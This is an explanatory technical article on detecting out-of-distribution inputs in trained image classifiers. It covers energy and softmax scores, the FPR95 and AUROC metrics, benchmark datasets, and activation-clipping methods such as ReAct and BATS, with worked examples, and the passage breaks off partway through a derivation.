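# Clipping hidden activations to detect out-of-distribution inputs: ReAct, BATS and their successors

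## Detecting unfamiliar inputs with a trained classifier

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that differ in kind from a model's training data. An image classifier assigns every image a label from a fixed list. A network trained to recognise ten kinds of animal and vehicle will therefore assign one of those ten labels to a photograph of a house number. An OOD detector determines whether the classifier's label should be used.

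The probability a classifier assigns to its answer is a poor guide to whether the input is unfamiliar. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. Such errors can do harm when people act on the output. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) describes a vehicle that crashes because it fails to recognise an object missing from its training set. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a diagnostic system that misjudges a disease it has no label for. A detector that flags the input in time lets the system call a human or fall back to a safe state.

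### From an image to class probabilities

One example of a trained classifier is a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network receives each image as a grid of pixel values, and each hidden layer computes new numbers, called activations, from the numbers in the layer before it. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, while only deeper layers respond to features tied to the meaning of the image.

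The last hidden layer is the penultimate layer. In this network it has 512 units, so by that point the image has become a list of 512 activations, written h. A ResNet sets negative activations to zero before they reach this layer, which gives them a floor but no ceiling. The final layer is linear:

f = Wh + b

For each class, W holds one row of 512 weights and b holds one constant. The results, f₁ to f₁₀, are the logits. Each logit includes a weighted sum of all 512 activations, so a single large activation can change it a lot. For example, an activation of 10 with a weight of 0.3 adds 3 to the logit.

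The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(fₖ) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f₁₀))

The softmax probabilities always sum to one over the ten labels, so the classifier can't assign any probability to "none of these". Hendrycks and Gimpel note that small additions to the logits can change the probabilities substantially because the exponential function grows so fast.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

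Most researchers call an input in-distribution (ID) if its true class is one the network was trained to name, and OOD if it is not. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls the arrival of new classes semantic shift and contrasts it with covariate shift, in which the classes stay the same but the inputs look different. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats a blurry photograph of a dog as ID for a classifier with a "dog" label, because the classifier should still recognise the dog.

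This definition excludes some real failures. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) contrasts a system that encounters a bicycle, a category it has no label for, with a system deployed at night among familiar categories. The second may well perform worse than by day, but its inputs are not OOD under this definition. For high-risk work such as medical imaging, Yang and colleagues accept a stricter rule, under which the model should reject any input that deviates from its training data. Using clipping for that purpose requires tests that the standard benchmarks do not include.

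A photograph can show several objects, so *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) counts an image as OOD only if no object from any training class appears in it, even in the background. A picture of a zebra filed under "striped" in a texture collection is therefore ID for a classifier with a "zebra" label.

### Scores and the detection threshold

A detector of the kind treated here reduces each input x to a single number, the score S(x), and compares it with a detection threshold τ. It accepts x as ID if S(x) ≥ τ and flags it as OOD if S(x) < τ. Setting τ takes only ID data. The usual choice accepts 95% of ID inputs, at the price of a false alarm on one familiar input in twenty. (Papers also write λ or γ for this threshold.)

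The softmax score, also called maximum softmax probability or MSP, is the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed. It is simply the largest class probability:

softmax score = max pₖ

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score, which skips the conversion to probabilities and works on the logits:

energy score = log(exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

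Here K is the number of classes and the logarithm is natural. Suppose a classifier with three classes produces the logits 6, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are about 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 413.5. The softmax score is 403.4 / 413.5, or 0.976. The energy score is log 413.5, or 6.02, slightly above the largest logit.

Subtracting 4 from every logit gives 2, −2 and −3. The softmax score is still 0.976, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, but the energy score drops to 2.02. Liu and colleagues state that the logarithm of the softmax score equals the largest logit minus the energy score. If familiar inputs tend to produce larger logits overall, the softmax score discards that information. In a real example from their paper, a CIFAR-10 image and a house-number image had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

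Both scores measure unfamiliarity only indirectly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) objects that methods based on a classifier's uncertainty conflate being uncertain with being OOD. For example, an ordinary photograph can also get a low softmax score if it falls between two similar training classes.

From here on, a higher score means a more familiar input, though papers differ on this convention. Energy is defined with a minus sign and is lower for ID inputs, so Liu and colleagues negate it before using it as a score. The software library PyTorch-OOD returns outlier scores, which are higher for OOD inputs, according to its *General Information*. Anyone combining code from two sources should check the sign first, since a reversed score turns an AUROC of 90% into 10%.

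### FPR95 and AUROC

Two numbers summarise how well a score separates ID from OOD inputs. The following scores are made up.

| Inputs | Scores |
|---|---|
| 20 ID | 4.1, 6.0, 6.4, 6.9, 7.2, 7.5, 7.8, 8.1, 8.3, 8.6, 8.8, 9.0, 9.3, 9.5, 9.8, 10.1, 10.4, 10.9, 11.3, 12.0 |
| 5 OOD | 3.0, 4.5, 5.2, 6.6, 8.9 |

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when τ is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With τ = 6.0, the detector accepts 19 of the 20 ID inputs. It also accepts two of the five OOD inputs, those with scores of 6.6 and 8.9, so FPR95 is 40%.

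AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores above a random OOD input, so random scoring gives 50% and higher is better. The 20 ID and 5 OOD inputs in the table form 100 such pairs. The OOD input at 3.0 scores below all 20 ID inputs, those at 4.5 and 5.2 score below 19 each, the one at 6.6 scores below 17, and the one at 8.9 scores below 9. In total, 84 pairs are correctly ordered, which gives an AUROC of 84%.

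AUROC can change while FPR95 stays the same. If the OOD input at 8.9 had scored 6.1 instead, AUROC would rise to 93% but FPR95 would stay at 40%, since the detector would still accept that input. On real data, switching to a different score can improve one metric and worsen the other. When Liu and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10 with images of house numbers as the OOD inputs, replacing the softmax score with the energy score cut FPR95 from 48.49% to 35.59%, but AUROC fell from 91.89% to 90.96%.

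FPR95 also depends on which group counts as "positive", and this can differ between papers. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. For the table, this would be 55%, because catching all five OOD inputs means flagging 11 familiar ones. AUROC is the same under either definition.

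### Batch normalisation

Many convolutional networks contain layers that rescale activations, and one of the clipping methods takes its limits from them. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the technique to make training faster and more stable. In a convolutional network it works on channels. A channel is the set of values that one learned filter produces at every position in the image, and all of them share the same rescaling. For an incoming value x, a trained batch normalisation (BN) layer computes

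y = γ · (x − m) / √(v + ε) + β

where m and v are the channel's mean and variance as recorded during training, γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learned along with its weights, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training the layer uses the mean and variance of the current batch of examples. Afterwards it uses the recorded values, so the output for one image no longer depends on which other images accompany it.

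Over the training data, a channel's output has a mean of about β and a standard deviation of about γ (assuming γ is positive). The layer does not limit how far the output for a new input can be from that mean. If m = 2, √v = 0.5, γ = 1.5 and β = 1, an incoming value of 3 becomes 4, which is two standard deviations above the channel's mean output. An incoming value of 6 becomes 13, which is eight standard deviations above it.

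*Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the clipping method BATS, uses μ for the learned shift and σ for the learned scale. Those letters usually suggest the recorded mean and spread of the incoming values.

### The usual test sets

Researchers test a detector by pairing the classifier's own test images with images from other collections. The large-scale standard is ImageNet-1k, with 1,000 classes of everyday objects and animals. Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, assembled the four OOD sets that the ReAct and BATS papers both use:

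- iNaturalist: 10,000 photographs from 110 classes of plants
- SUN: 10,000 scenes from 50 nature-related categories, such as forest and iceberg
- Places: 10,000 scenes from 50 categories
- Textures: 5,640 images of textural patterns

Huang and Li moved to ImageNet because results on small label sets did not hold for large ones. As they increased the number of training classes from 50 to 1,000, the FPR95 of the softmax score rose from 17.34% to 76.94%.

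The smaller benchmarks use CIFAR-10 or the 100-class CIFAR-100 as ID data. Their usual OOD sets are SVHN (house numbers), Textures, Places365, iSUN and two versions of the scene dataset LSUN, one cropped and one resized. Zhang and colleagues dropped the resized version because visible artefacts in its images make detection trivial.

The difficulty of a test depends heavily on how closely the OOD images resemble the training data. In *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) call a dataset near-OOD if it differs from the ID data only in its classes, and far-OOD if the images also differ plainly in style or domain. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 is near-OOD and images of house numbers are far-OOD. This distinction is hard to make by meaning for ImageNet, which has 1,000 varied classes, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its OOD datasets by how difficult they were for detectors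 in practice.

| ID data | Customary OOD sets | Near-OOD in OpenOOD v1.5 | Far-OOD in OpenOOD v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | iNaturalist, SUN, Places, Textures | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, Textures, Places365, iSUN, LSUN (two versions) | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | the same six | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |

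For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues measured the energy score's AUROC at 75.89% on the near sets and 89.47% on the far sets. Far sets are not always easier, however, since on CIFAR-100 the same score did slightly worse on them (79.77%) than on the near sets (80.91%). The sets usually used with ImageNet are mostly far-OOD, so a good result on them is little evidence that a method can detect inputs that resemble the training data.

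Some of these sets also contain images that are not OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of several collections and found ImageNet classes in 59.5% of those from Places, 25.6% of those from Textures and 2.5% of those from iNaturalist. The figure for SSB-hard, one of the near-OOD sets, was 41.6%. In response, Bitterwolf's group built NINCO and checked each of its 5,879 images by hand. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder set of 655 images from ImageNet's validation set whose true class is not an ImageNet class. It paired eight classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet with 21 detectors, and the best combination still had an FPR95 of 64.4%.

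### Where clipping fits

Clipping is a post hoc method, meaning it works on a trained network without retraining it. Other approaches change the training, some by adding collected examples of OOD inputs, but Yang and colleagues note in their 2021 survey that the overhead of retraining can be prohibitive in production. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) divides post hoc methods into those that define a score, such as energy, and those that enhance a score by altering what it is computed from. Clipping enhances a score by changing the activations that produce the logits, from which the score is then computed. ReAct applies one upper limit to every unit of the penultimate layer, while BATS uses the BN layers to confine each channel to its typical range in training.

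## How to check whether unfamiliar inputs cause abnormal activations

Capping activations improves detection only if it changes the scores of OOD inputs differently from those of ID inputs. ReAct is based on the observation that OOD inputs raise some units of the penultimate layer far above their usual values. This happens in only some networks, so it is worth checking before adding a clip.

### The pattern in an ImageNet classifier

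Sun and colleagues ran ImageNet images (ID) and iNaturalist plant photographs (OOD) through a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They computed the mean and standard deviation of each penultimate-layer unit's activation on each dataset, then plotted these values across all units. For ImageNet, both the means and the standard deviations were nearly constant across units. The iNaturalist means varied widely, with sharp peaks at some units.

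The same group also made a histogram of the unit means for each of the four usual OOD sets. All four histograms were positively skewed, with a heavier tail above the median than below it. This skew across units means that some units have unusually high averages over a whole OOD set, but it does not describe how one unit's activation varies from image to image.

Clipping can reduce a logit when activations are uneven, even if their total is normal. Suppose a layer has four units, all with a weight of 1 for some class. An ID image gives 0.5 in every unit, and an OOD image gives 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.7. Both add 2.0 to the logit. Clipping each activation at 1 doesn't change the ID image's contribution but reduces the OOD image's to 1.3.

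The abnormal activation pattern is much fainter in early layers, and clipping there makes detection worse. Sun and colleagues clipped activations after each of the ResNet-50's four blocks in turn. Average FPR95 was 58.41% without clipping. It rose to 84.83%, 76.25% and 63.87% with clipping after the first, second and third blocks, and fell to 31.43% with clipping after the fourth. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 gave the same ordering. Clipping an early layer also distorts the input to every later one, so these results don't cleanly test the link between the pattern and the benefit of clipping.

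### Mismatched batch normalisation as a cause

Sun and colleagues offer batch normalisation (BN) as "one plausible explanation" for the peaks. A BN layer normalises its inputs using the mean and spread recorded in training. If OOD images produce inputs with a different mean and spread, the layer no longer brings them into its usual output range.

The channel in the earlier example has a recorded mean of 2 and standard deviation of 0.5, and its output for training images has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5. If OOD images produce incoming values with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the channel's output for them has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.

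The mismatch can also lower the outputs. With an incoming mean of 1, the mean output would be −2, and ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, would turn most of the outputs into zeros. Because ReLU removes most of the effect of downward mismatches but keeps upward ones, it may account for some of the positive skew. Sun and colleagues do not determine the cause of the skew.

Re-estimating the BN means and variances on a batch of OOD images tests the explanation. When the OOD images were run through the network with the new values, the peaks disappeared and the plot looked like the one for ImageNet images. The table gives the AUROC of the energy score in per cent.

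| OOD set | Unclipped | Clipped with ReAct | Re-estimated BN statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 89.95 | 96.22 | 99.59 |
| SUN | 85.89 | 94.20 | 99.09 |
| Places | 82.86 | 91.58 | 98.32 |
| Textures | 85.99 | 89.80 | 91.43 |

The SUN and Places labels here follow the paper's main results. The paper's table for this test swaps them, apparently by mistake, since its unclipped and clipped figures match the main results only when the labels are switched back. *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world*, the first author's thesis (Sun, 2023), has the same discrepancy. Readers quoting the re-estimated figures for these two sets may need to check which labels they are using.

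In these results, clipping achieves between 56% and 70% of the gain from re-estimation, depending on the OOD set. Re-estimation can't be used in a deployed system because it needs a batch of OOD images, and assembling that batch would require detecting them first. In deployment, OOD inputs arrive one at a time or mixed with familiar ones. Sun and colleagues therefore treat the re-estimated figures as an upper bound on what ReAct could achieve.

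The AUROC of 99.59% makes the experiment look like stronger evidence about the cause than it is. Normalising a batch by its own mean and spread gives every BN channel its usual output mean and spread, whatever the images show, so a flatter plot was almost inevitable. The procedure also treated OOD images differently from ID images before scoring them, so the scores depended partly on already knowing which images were OOD. BN can't be the only cause, since Sun and colleagues saw similar peaks in a network with weight normalisation, which does not rely on recorded means and variances.

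### What ReLU networks can do far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks become almost certain of some class on inputs far enough from the origin in almost any direction. This gives a reason to expect extreme activations with or without batch normalization.

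The argument uses the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. The network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If we multiply an input x by a growing factor α, the scaled input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate as α increases, and the rates generally differ between classes.

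If two classes have logits of 0.3α and 0.1α, the gap between them is 2 at α = 10, and the softmax probability of the first class is 0.88. At α = 50, the gap is 10 and the probability rises to 0.99995. The proof requires that no two classes have identical weights within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network.

The theorem is about confidence, although Sun and colleagues cite it as a result about activations. The two are linked because the final layer's weights are fixed, so the gaps between logits can grow without limit only if at least one penultimate activation does too. For the same reason, an upper limit on every activation bounds the logits, since ReLU already keeps activations from being negative.

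However, Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. The structure of a ReLU network does not rule out extreme activations, but we have to measure the activations to know whether a photograph of an unfamiliar plant produces them.

### Networks that do not show the pattern

Zhu and colleagues made the same per-unit plot for WideResNet-28-10, a wider variant of ResNet that they used in their CIFAR experiments. The OOD means did not always vary more than the ID means. For Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the means and standard deviations were smaller than for the other datasets. Such inputs have few abnormal peaks for an upper limit to remove, and the limit may change ID activations more.

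Their detection results fit this. With a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the energy score's FPR95 on Tiny ImageNet was 17.58% without clipping, 18.85% with ReAct and 25.17% with BATS. On resized LSUN scenes, it was 28.44% without clipping, 16.52% with ReAct and 11.98% with BATS. So clipping the same network at the same limits can improve detection on one OOD set and worsen it on another. Both methods made FPR95 worse on Tiny ImageNet for all four networks, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet trained on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

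Zhu and colleagues attribute the loss to information that clipping destroys. To check this, they widened the BATS interval on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 3 to 8 standard deviations on either side of the mean, and FPR95 on Tiny ImageNet fell from 17.75% to 15.10%. But the unclipped energy score already achieved 15.18%, so widening the interval mostly just reversed the loss from clipping.

Guglielmo and Masana sorted each input's activations by size, then averaged the values at each rank across inputs to get one profile for the ID data and one for each OOD set. Subtracting the ID profile from an OOD profile shows whether a typical OOD input's largest activations are larger or smaller than those of a typical ID input.

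Sorting each image's activations before averaging across images can reveal peaks that a per-unit plot hides. Suppose a layer has three units, and two images give it the activations (3.0, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.6, 2.0). The per-unit means are an unremarkable 1.55, 0.5 and 1.1, but the sorted profile is 2.5, 0.5 and 0.15, which reflects the one dominant activation in each image. The sorted plot shows how peaked the activations of individual images are, which matters because a clip acts on each image separately. The per-unit plot shows which units run high over a whole collection, so it is worth making both.

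For the ImageNet ResNet-50, the largest OOD activations lay above the ID profile and the smallest lay below it, consistent with ReAct's explanation. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 showed the reverse pattern. On average, ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, resembled the CIFAR-10 model. The table shows these profiles alongside the energy score's results with and without ReAct, averaged over the OpenOOD test sets.

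| Network and ID data | Largest OOD activations, relative to ID | AUROC, unclipped → ReAct | FPR95, unclipped → ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | higher | 84.03 → 87.15 | 50.46 → 42.46 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-200 | lower | 87.51 → 88.13 | 45.01 → 42.10 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | lower | 80.15 → 80.52 | 56.26 → 54.93 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | lower | 90.00 → 89.31 | 48.24 → 51.12 |

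ReAct helped most in the one network where the largest OOD activations were higher than the ID ones. In the other three, its effect ranged from a modest gain to a loss, even though Guglielmo and Masana report each method at its best setting. Four networks are too few to establish a rule, but the ordering is what we would expect if ReAct's explanation is right.

ImageNet-200 behaved like CIFAR and not like ImageNet, so Guglielmo and Masana suggest that the profile depends more on the model than on the dataset. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, since the two ImageNet networks also differ in their number of classes. In practice, a profile measured on another network, even one trained on similar images, is a poor substitute for measuring one's own.

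### Why a clip can help without the pattern

Three of the four networks in the table improved, two of them only slightly, so high OOD peaks can't be the full explanation. An experiment by Guglielmo and Masana points to the spread of the scores as another factor. While studying their own method, Ranked Activation Shift, they lowered only the activations that exceeded the ID profile at their rank and compared the energy scores before and after.

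On the ImageNet ResNet-50, the mean ID score fell from 17.16 to 16.16, while the average over the OOD sets fell from 12.31 to 11.85. The ID mean fell about twice as far, so the gap between the means shrank from 4.85 to 4.31. AUROC still rose by 2.01 points because both the ID and OOD scores became less spread out. The standard deviation of the ID scores fell from 4.38 to 3.29, so the gap measured in ID standard deviations grew from 1.11 to 1.31.

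Sun and colleagues attributed ReAct's benefit to a larger reduction in OOD activations than in ID activations. The experiment does not refute this for ReAct, because lowering activations rank by rank differs from applying one fixed limit. But it does mean that comparing only means can miss a real improvement. Zhu and colleagues likewise justify BATS by reduced variance, without assuming that OOD activations are skewed. They assume that a classifier handles extreme values poorly because few of them occurred in training.

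### A procedure for checking a network

The following steps need a trained network, its usual preprocessing code and a few thousand images. Steps 1 to 5 describe the activations, and step 6 tests how clipping changes the scores.

1. **Collect the images.** Use held-out ID images and at least two OOD sets, one of them close to the training data, and keep the sets separate. Pooling them would have hidden the Tiny ImageNet result. Set aside other OOD images for the final test. If no OOD images are available, Sun and colleagues used Gaussian noise images, with every pixel value drawn from a normal distribution, and found that these also produced overly high activations in the ResNet-50. Noise is nothing like a near-OOD photograph, though, so it is at best a check on gross departures.

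2. **Record the activations in evaluation mode.** Save the vector that enters the final linear layer for every image. In training mode, BN would normalise an all-OOD batch by its own mean and spread. That repeats the re-estimation experiment by accident: the peaks vanish and AUROC comes out far too high.

3. **Plot the mean and standard deviation of each unit.** Draw ID and OOD on the same axes, with the units in the same order, and add a histogram of the unit means for each OOD set. Splitting the ID images into two halves and plotting both shows how much unevenness comes from sampling alone.

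4. **Plot the sorted profiles.** Sort each image's activations, average by rank, and subtract the ID profile from each OOD profile. Few images are needed for this. Guglielmo and Masana found that a small sample of ID images gave a usable reference profile, and that held-out images worked about as well as training images.

5. **Measure what a limit would remove.** Choose a trial limit c, such as the value that 90% of ID activations stay below, and compute the average of max(h − c, 0) over all units and images in each set. This is the average amount that clipping takes off an activation, and on the ReAct account it should be larger for OOD images. For BATS, which also has a lower limit, plot histograms of individual channels before ReLU. If the ID histogram is far from bell-shaped, an interval of so many standard deviations around the mean describes its usual range badly.

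6. **Compare the scores before and after the trial clip.** Plot the energy scores of each set and note the means, the standard deviations, AUROC and FPR95. This catches a benefit that comes from narrower scores.

The patterns from steps 3 and 4 suggest what to expect in step 6:

| Pattern | Where researchers found it | What to expect from an upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| A few units with high OOD means; largest OOD activations above the ID profile | ResNet-50 on ImageNet | A clear gain |
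| Largest OOD activations below the ID profile | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 | A small gain or a loss |
| OOD means and spreads both unusually small | WideResNet-28-10, with Tiny ImageNet as OOD | A loss on that OOD set |
| ID and OOD plots hard to tell apart | Early blocks of the ImageNet ResNet-50 | Harm; try the penultimate layer |

These expectations come from a handful of networks, so if step 6 contradicts them, the measured scores should take precedence. If results differ between OOD sets, the most weight should go to the set most like the unfamiliar inputs the system is likely to receive.

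## Clipping every unit at one upper limit: ReAct

Sun and colleagues designed ReAct (Rectified Activations) to remove the peaks that OOD images caused in the ImageNet ResNet-50. It caps penultimate activations at the same limit c for every unit and input, so it adds a single number to the network.

### The procedure

Steps 1, 2 and 6 happen once, at set-up. Steps 3 to 5 run on every new input.

1. **Collect ID activations.** Run ID images through the network in evaluation mode and store the vector h that enters the final linear layer. With N images and m units, this gives N × m values.

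2. **Compute the limit.** Put all N × m values in one list and take the p-th percentile as c. With p = 90, the usual choice, 90% of ID activations lie below c.

3. **Clip.** Replace each activation of the new input by the smaller of itself and c: h̄ᵢ = min(hᵢ, c).

4. **Recompute the logits.** Use the clipped activations with the original weights and constants: f = Wh̄ + b.

5. **Compute the energy score** from these logits.

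6. **Set the detection threshold.** Apply steps 3 to 5 to held-out ID images and choose τ so that 95% of them score at or above it.

Suppose a layer has three units and the classifier has two classes, with weights (0.5, 1.0, 0.2) and (1.0, −0.5, 0.5) and both constants zero. An input with activations (0.4, 2.6, 0.9) has logits of 2.98 and −0.45 and an energy score of 3.01. Clipping at c = 1 changes only the middle activation, which drops from 2.6 to 1. The logits become 1.38 and 0.35, and the energy score falls to 1.69. The second logit rises because the clipped unit has a negative weight for that class. An input with no activation above 1 keeps the same score.

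Clipping also lowers the scores of many ID inputs, so step 6 comes last. A threshold set using unclipped scores would probably flag more than 5% of ID inputs.

Step 2 pools activations across all units and images. The supplement to *GEN* (2023) states this explicitly and compares ReAct with a variant, ReAct*, that takes the percentile from the current input's activations alone. That limit rises when an input's activations are unusually high, so it doesn't reflect what is normal for ID data. On ResNet-50-D, a modified ResNet-50, the energy score's average AUROC over four OOD sets was 71.25% unclipped, 71.55% with ReAct* and 77.68% with ReAct. On RepVGG, another convolutional network, however, ReAct cut AUROC from 76.29% to 65.42%, while ReAct* raised it to 77.60%.

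Implementations differ in how they obtain c. The Python library `detectors` computes it from ID data, with p = 90 by default, and uses at most 2.56 million activation values. This limit allows 1,250 images for a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 penultimate units, or 5,000 for a ResNet-18, which has 512. Shuffling the images first is essential because most ImageNet classes have about 1,300 training images, so a loader that reads them in class order would base a ResNet-50's c on a single class.

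pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.react* does not compute the limit from a percentile. The user sets the limit, and the default is 1.0, which matches the 90th percentile of the ImageNet ResNet-50's activations. If another network's activations were twice as large, a limit of 1.0 would affect it as a limit of 0.5 affects the ResNet-50, and the next table shows that 0.5 gives worse results there than no clipping.

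DEEL's notebook *ReAct method* offers a quick way to check an implementation. It trains a small network on the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and treats 5 to 9 as OOD. ReAct reduced the energy score's FPR95 from 39.5% to 17.5% and raised its AUROC from 93.3% to 96.0%. Results far from these on the same task would suggest a bug.

### How the percentile changes the result

Sun and colleagues varied p on the ImageNet ResNet-50. The detection figures are averages over the four usual OOD sets, and accuracy is the share of ID images that the clipped network classifies correctly.

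| Percentile p | Limit c | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) | ID accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | none | 58.41 | 86.17 | 75.08 |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.57 | 90.45 | 75.12 |
| 95 | 1.50 | 35.39 | 92.39 | 74.76 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31.43 | 92.95 | 73.75 |
| 85 | 0.84 | 34.08 | 92.05 | 72.91 |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.51 | 89.54 | 71.93 |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.62 | 74.14 | 67.14 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 74.70 | 57.55 | 1.22 |

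A very high limit works less well because it leaves most of the excess in place. At p = 99, an OOD activation of 2.0, twice the limit that worked best, is unchanged. Yet this setting achieves half of the best reduction in FPR95 while changing only 1% of ID activations, so much of the harm seems to come from a few very large values.

A low limit fails because it reduces every activation above c to c, which erases differences between inputs. If c were below every activation, each unit would output c, and every image would produce the same logits and score. At p = 10 the network is close to that state, since 90% of its ID activations become 0.06. Accuracy drops to 1.22%, and AUROC is not far above chance.

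As the limit drops, detection gets much worse well before classification does. At p = 65 the network still classifies 67.14% of ID images correctly, but FPR95 is 16 points higher than without clipping. This is probably because the predicted label depends only on which logit is largest, while the energy score depends on how large the logits are. Strong activations help give ID images a high score, and a limit of 0.5 clips them along with the OOD peaks.

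FPR95 rises by about 4 points when p goes from 90 to 95, and by about 10 when p drops from 90 to 80. If the right value for a similar network is uncertain, a higher percentile is therefore the safer choice. The table covers only one network, and the best setting may differ for others. Sun and colleagues chose p = 90 using Gaussian noise images in place of OOD data, and FPR95 on the real OOD sets was lowest at the same setting.

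At p = 90, accuracy falls by 1.33 percentage points, or about 13 extra errors per thousand familiar images. In the three-unit example, clipping shrank the first class's lead from 3.43 to 1.03, and with slightly different weights the second class would have overtaken it. In *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) contrast clipping with multiplying all of an input's activations by one positive factor, which they use because it preserves the order of the logits. ReAct can avoid this loss of accuracy by taking the label from the unclipped activations and using the clipped ones only for the score.

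### Results with the energy score

All four networks in the table below use p = 90. The ImageNet figures are averages over four OOD sets and the CIFAR figures over six.

| Network and ID data | FPR95 (%), unclipped → ReAct | AUROC (%), unclipped → ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 58.41 → 31.43 | 86.17 → 92.95 |
| MobileNet-v2, ImageNet | 62.39 → 45.02 | 84.91 → 89.47 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 35.60 → 32.91 | 93.57 → 94.27 |
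| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 71.93 → 59.61 | 82.82 → 87.48 |

The abstract of the ReAct paper reports a 25.05% reduction in FPR95 on ImageNet as its main result. This is a drop in percentage points, from 56.48% with ODIN, the best earlier method on the ResNet-50, to 31.43% with ReAct. ODIN is a variant of the softmax score that slightly perturbs the image first. In relative terms, ReAct removed 44% of ODIN's false acceptances. Compared with the same energy score without clipping, ReAct lowered FPR95 by 26.98 points. This comparison isolates the effect of the clip, so it is more useful for deciding whether to add it.

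On MobileNet-v2, a small network meant for phones and similar devices, clipping lowered FPR95 by 17.37 points relative to the plain energy score and by 9.18 relative to ODIN. The gains were fairly even across datasets, from 15 points on SUN to nearly 20 on Textures. They varied more on ResNet-50, where FPR95 fell from 55.72% to 20.38% on iNaturalist, from 59.26% to 24.20% on SUN and from 64.92% to 33.85% on Places, but only from 53.72% to 47.30% on Textures. Textures therefore gained the least on ResNet-50 and the most on MobileNet-v2, although the ID data and the percentile were the same. A good average also doesn't mean that the detector is safe to rely on, since with ResNet-50 it still accepts almost half of the texture images as familiar.

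The CIFAR averages hide some losses. The next table gives FPR95 in per cent for each OOD set.

| OOD set | CIFAR-10, unclipped → ReAct | CIFAR-100, unclipped → ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 54.41 → 49.77 | 81.74 → 70.81 |
| Textures | 55.23 → 47.96 | 85.87 → 59.15 |
| iSUN | 27.52 → 20.84 | 73.36 → 51.89 |
| LSUN, resized | 23.45 → 17.94 | 73.57 → 54.47 |
| LSUN, cropped | 10.19 → 16.99 | 34.78 → 39.99 |
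| Places365 | 42.77 → 43.97 | 82.23 → 81.33 |

Clipping made detection of the cropped LSUN scenes worse for both networks. The unclipped score already detected these scenes more easily than any other set, so removing peaks may have helped too little to make up for the harm from flattening ID activations. This explanation fits the numbers, but Sun and colleagues did not test it. Detection of Places365 hardly changed. Most of the improvement on CIFAR-100 came from Textures, iSUN and the resized LSUN scenes.

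ReAct has done less well in later tests on small images. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) found that ReAct at the 90th percentile worsened the average error of all nine scores it was combined with, on both a VGG-13 and a ResNet-18.

### How much an activation is expected to lose

Sun and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why one limit should affect OOD inputs more than ID inputs. They compare how much clipping reduces an activation, on average, for each kind of input.

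Clipping an activation z at c reduces it by max(z − c, 0), which is z − c when z is above c and zero otherwise. The expected reduction is the average of this amount over the whole distribution of z.

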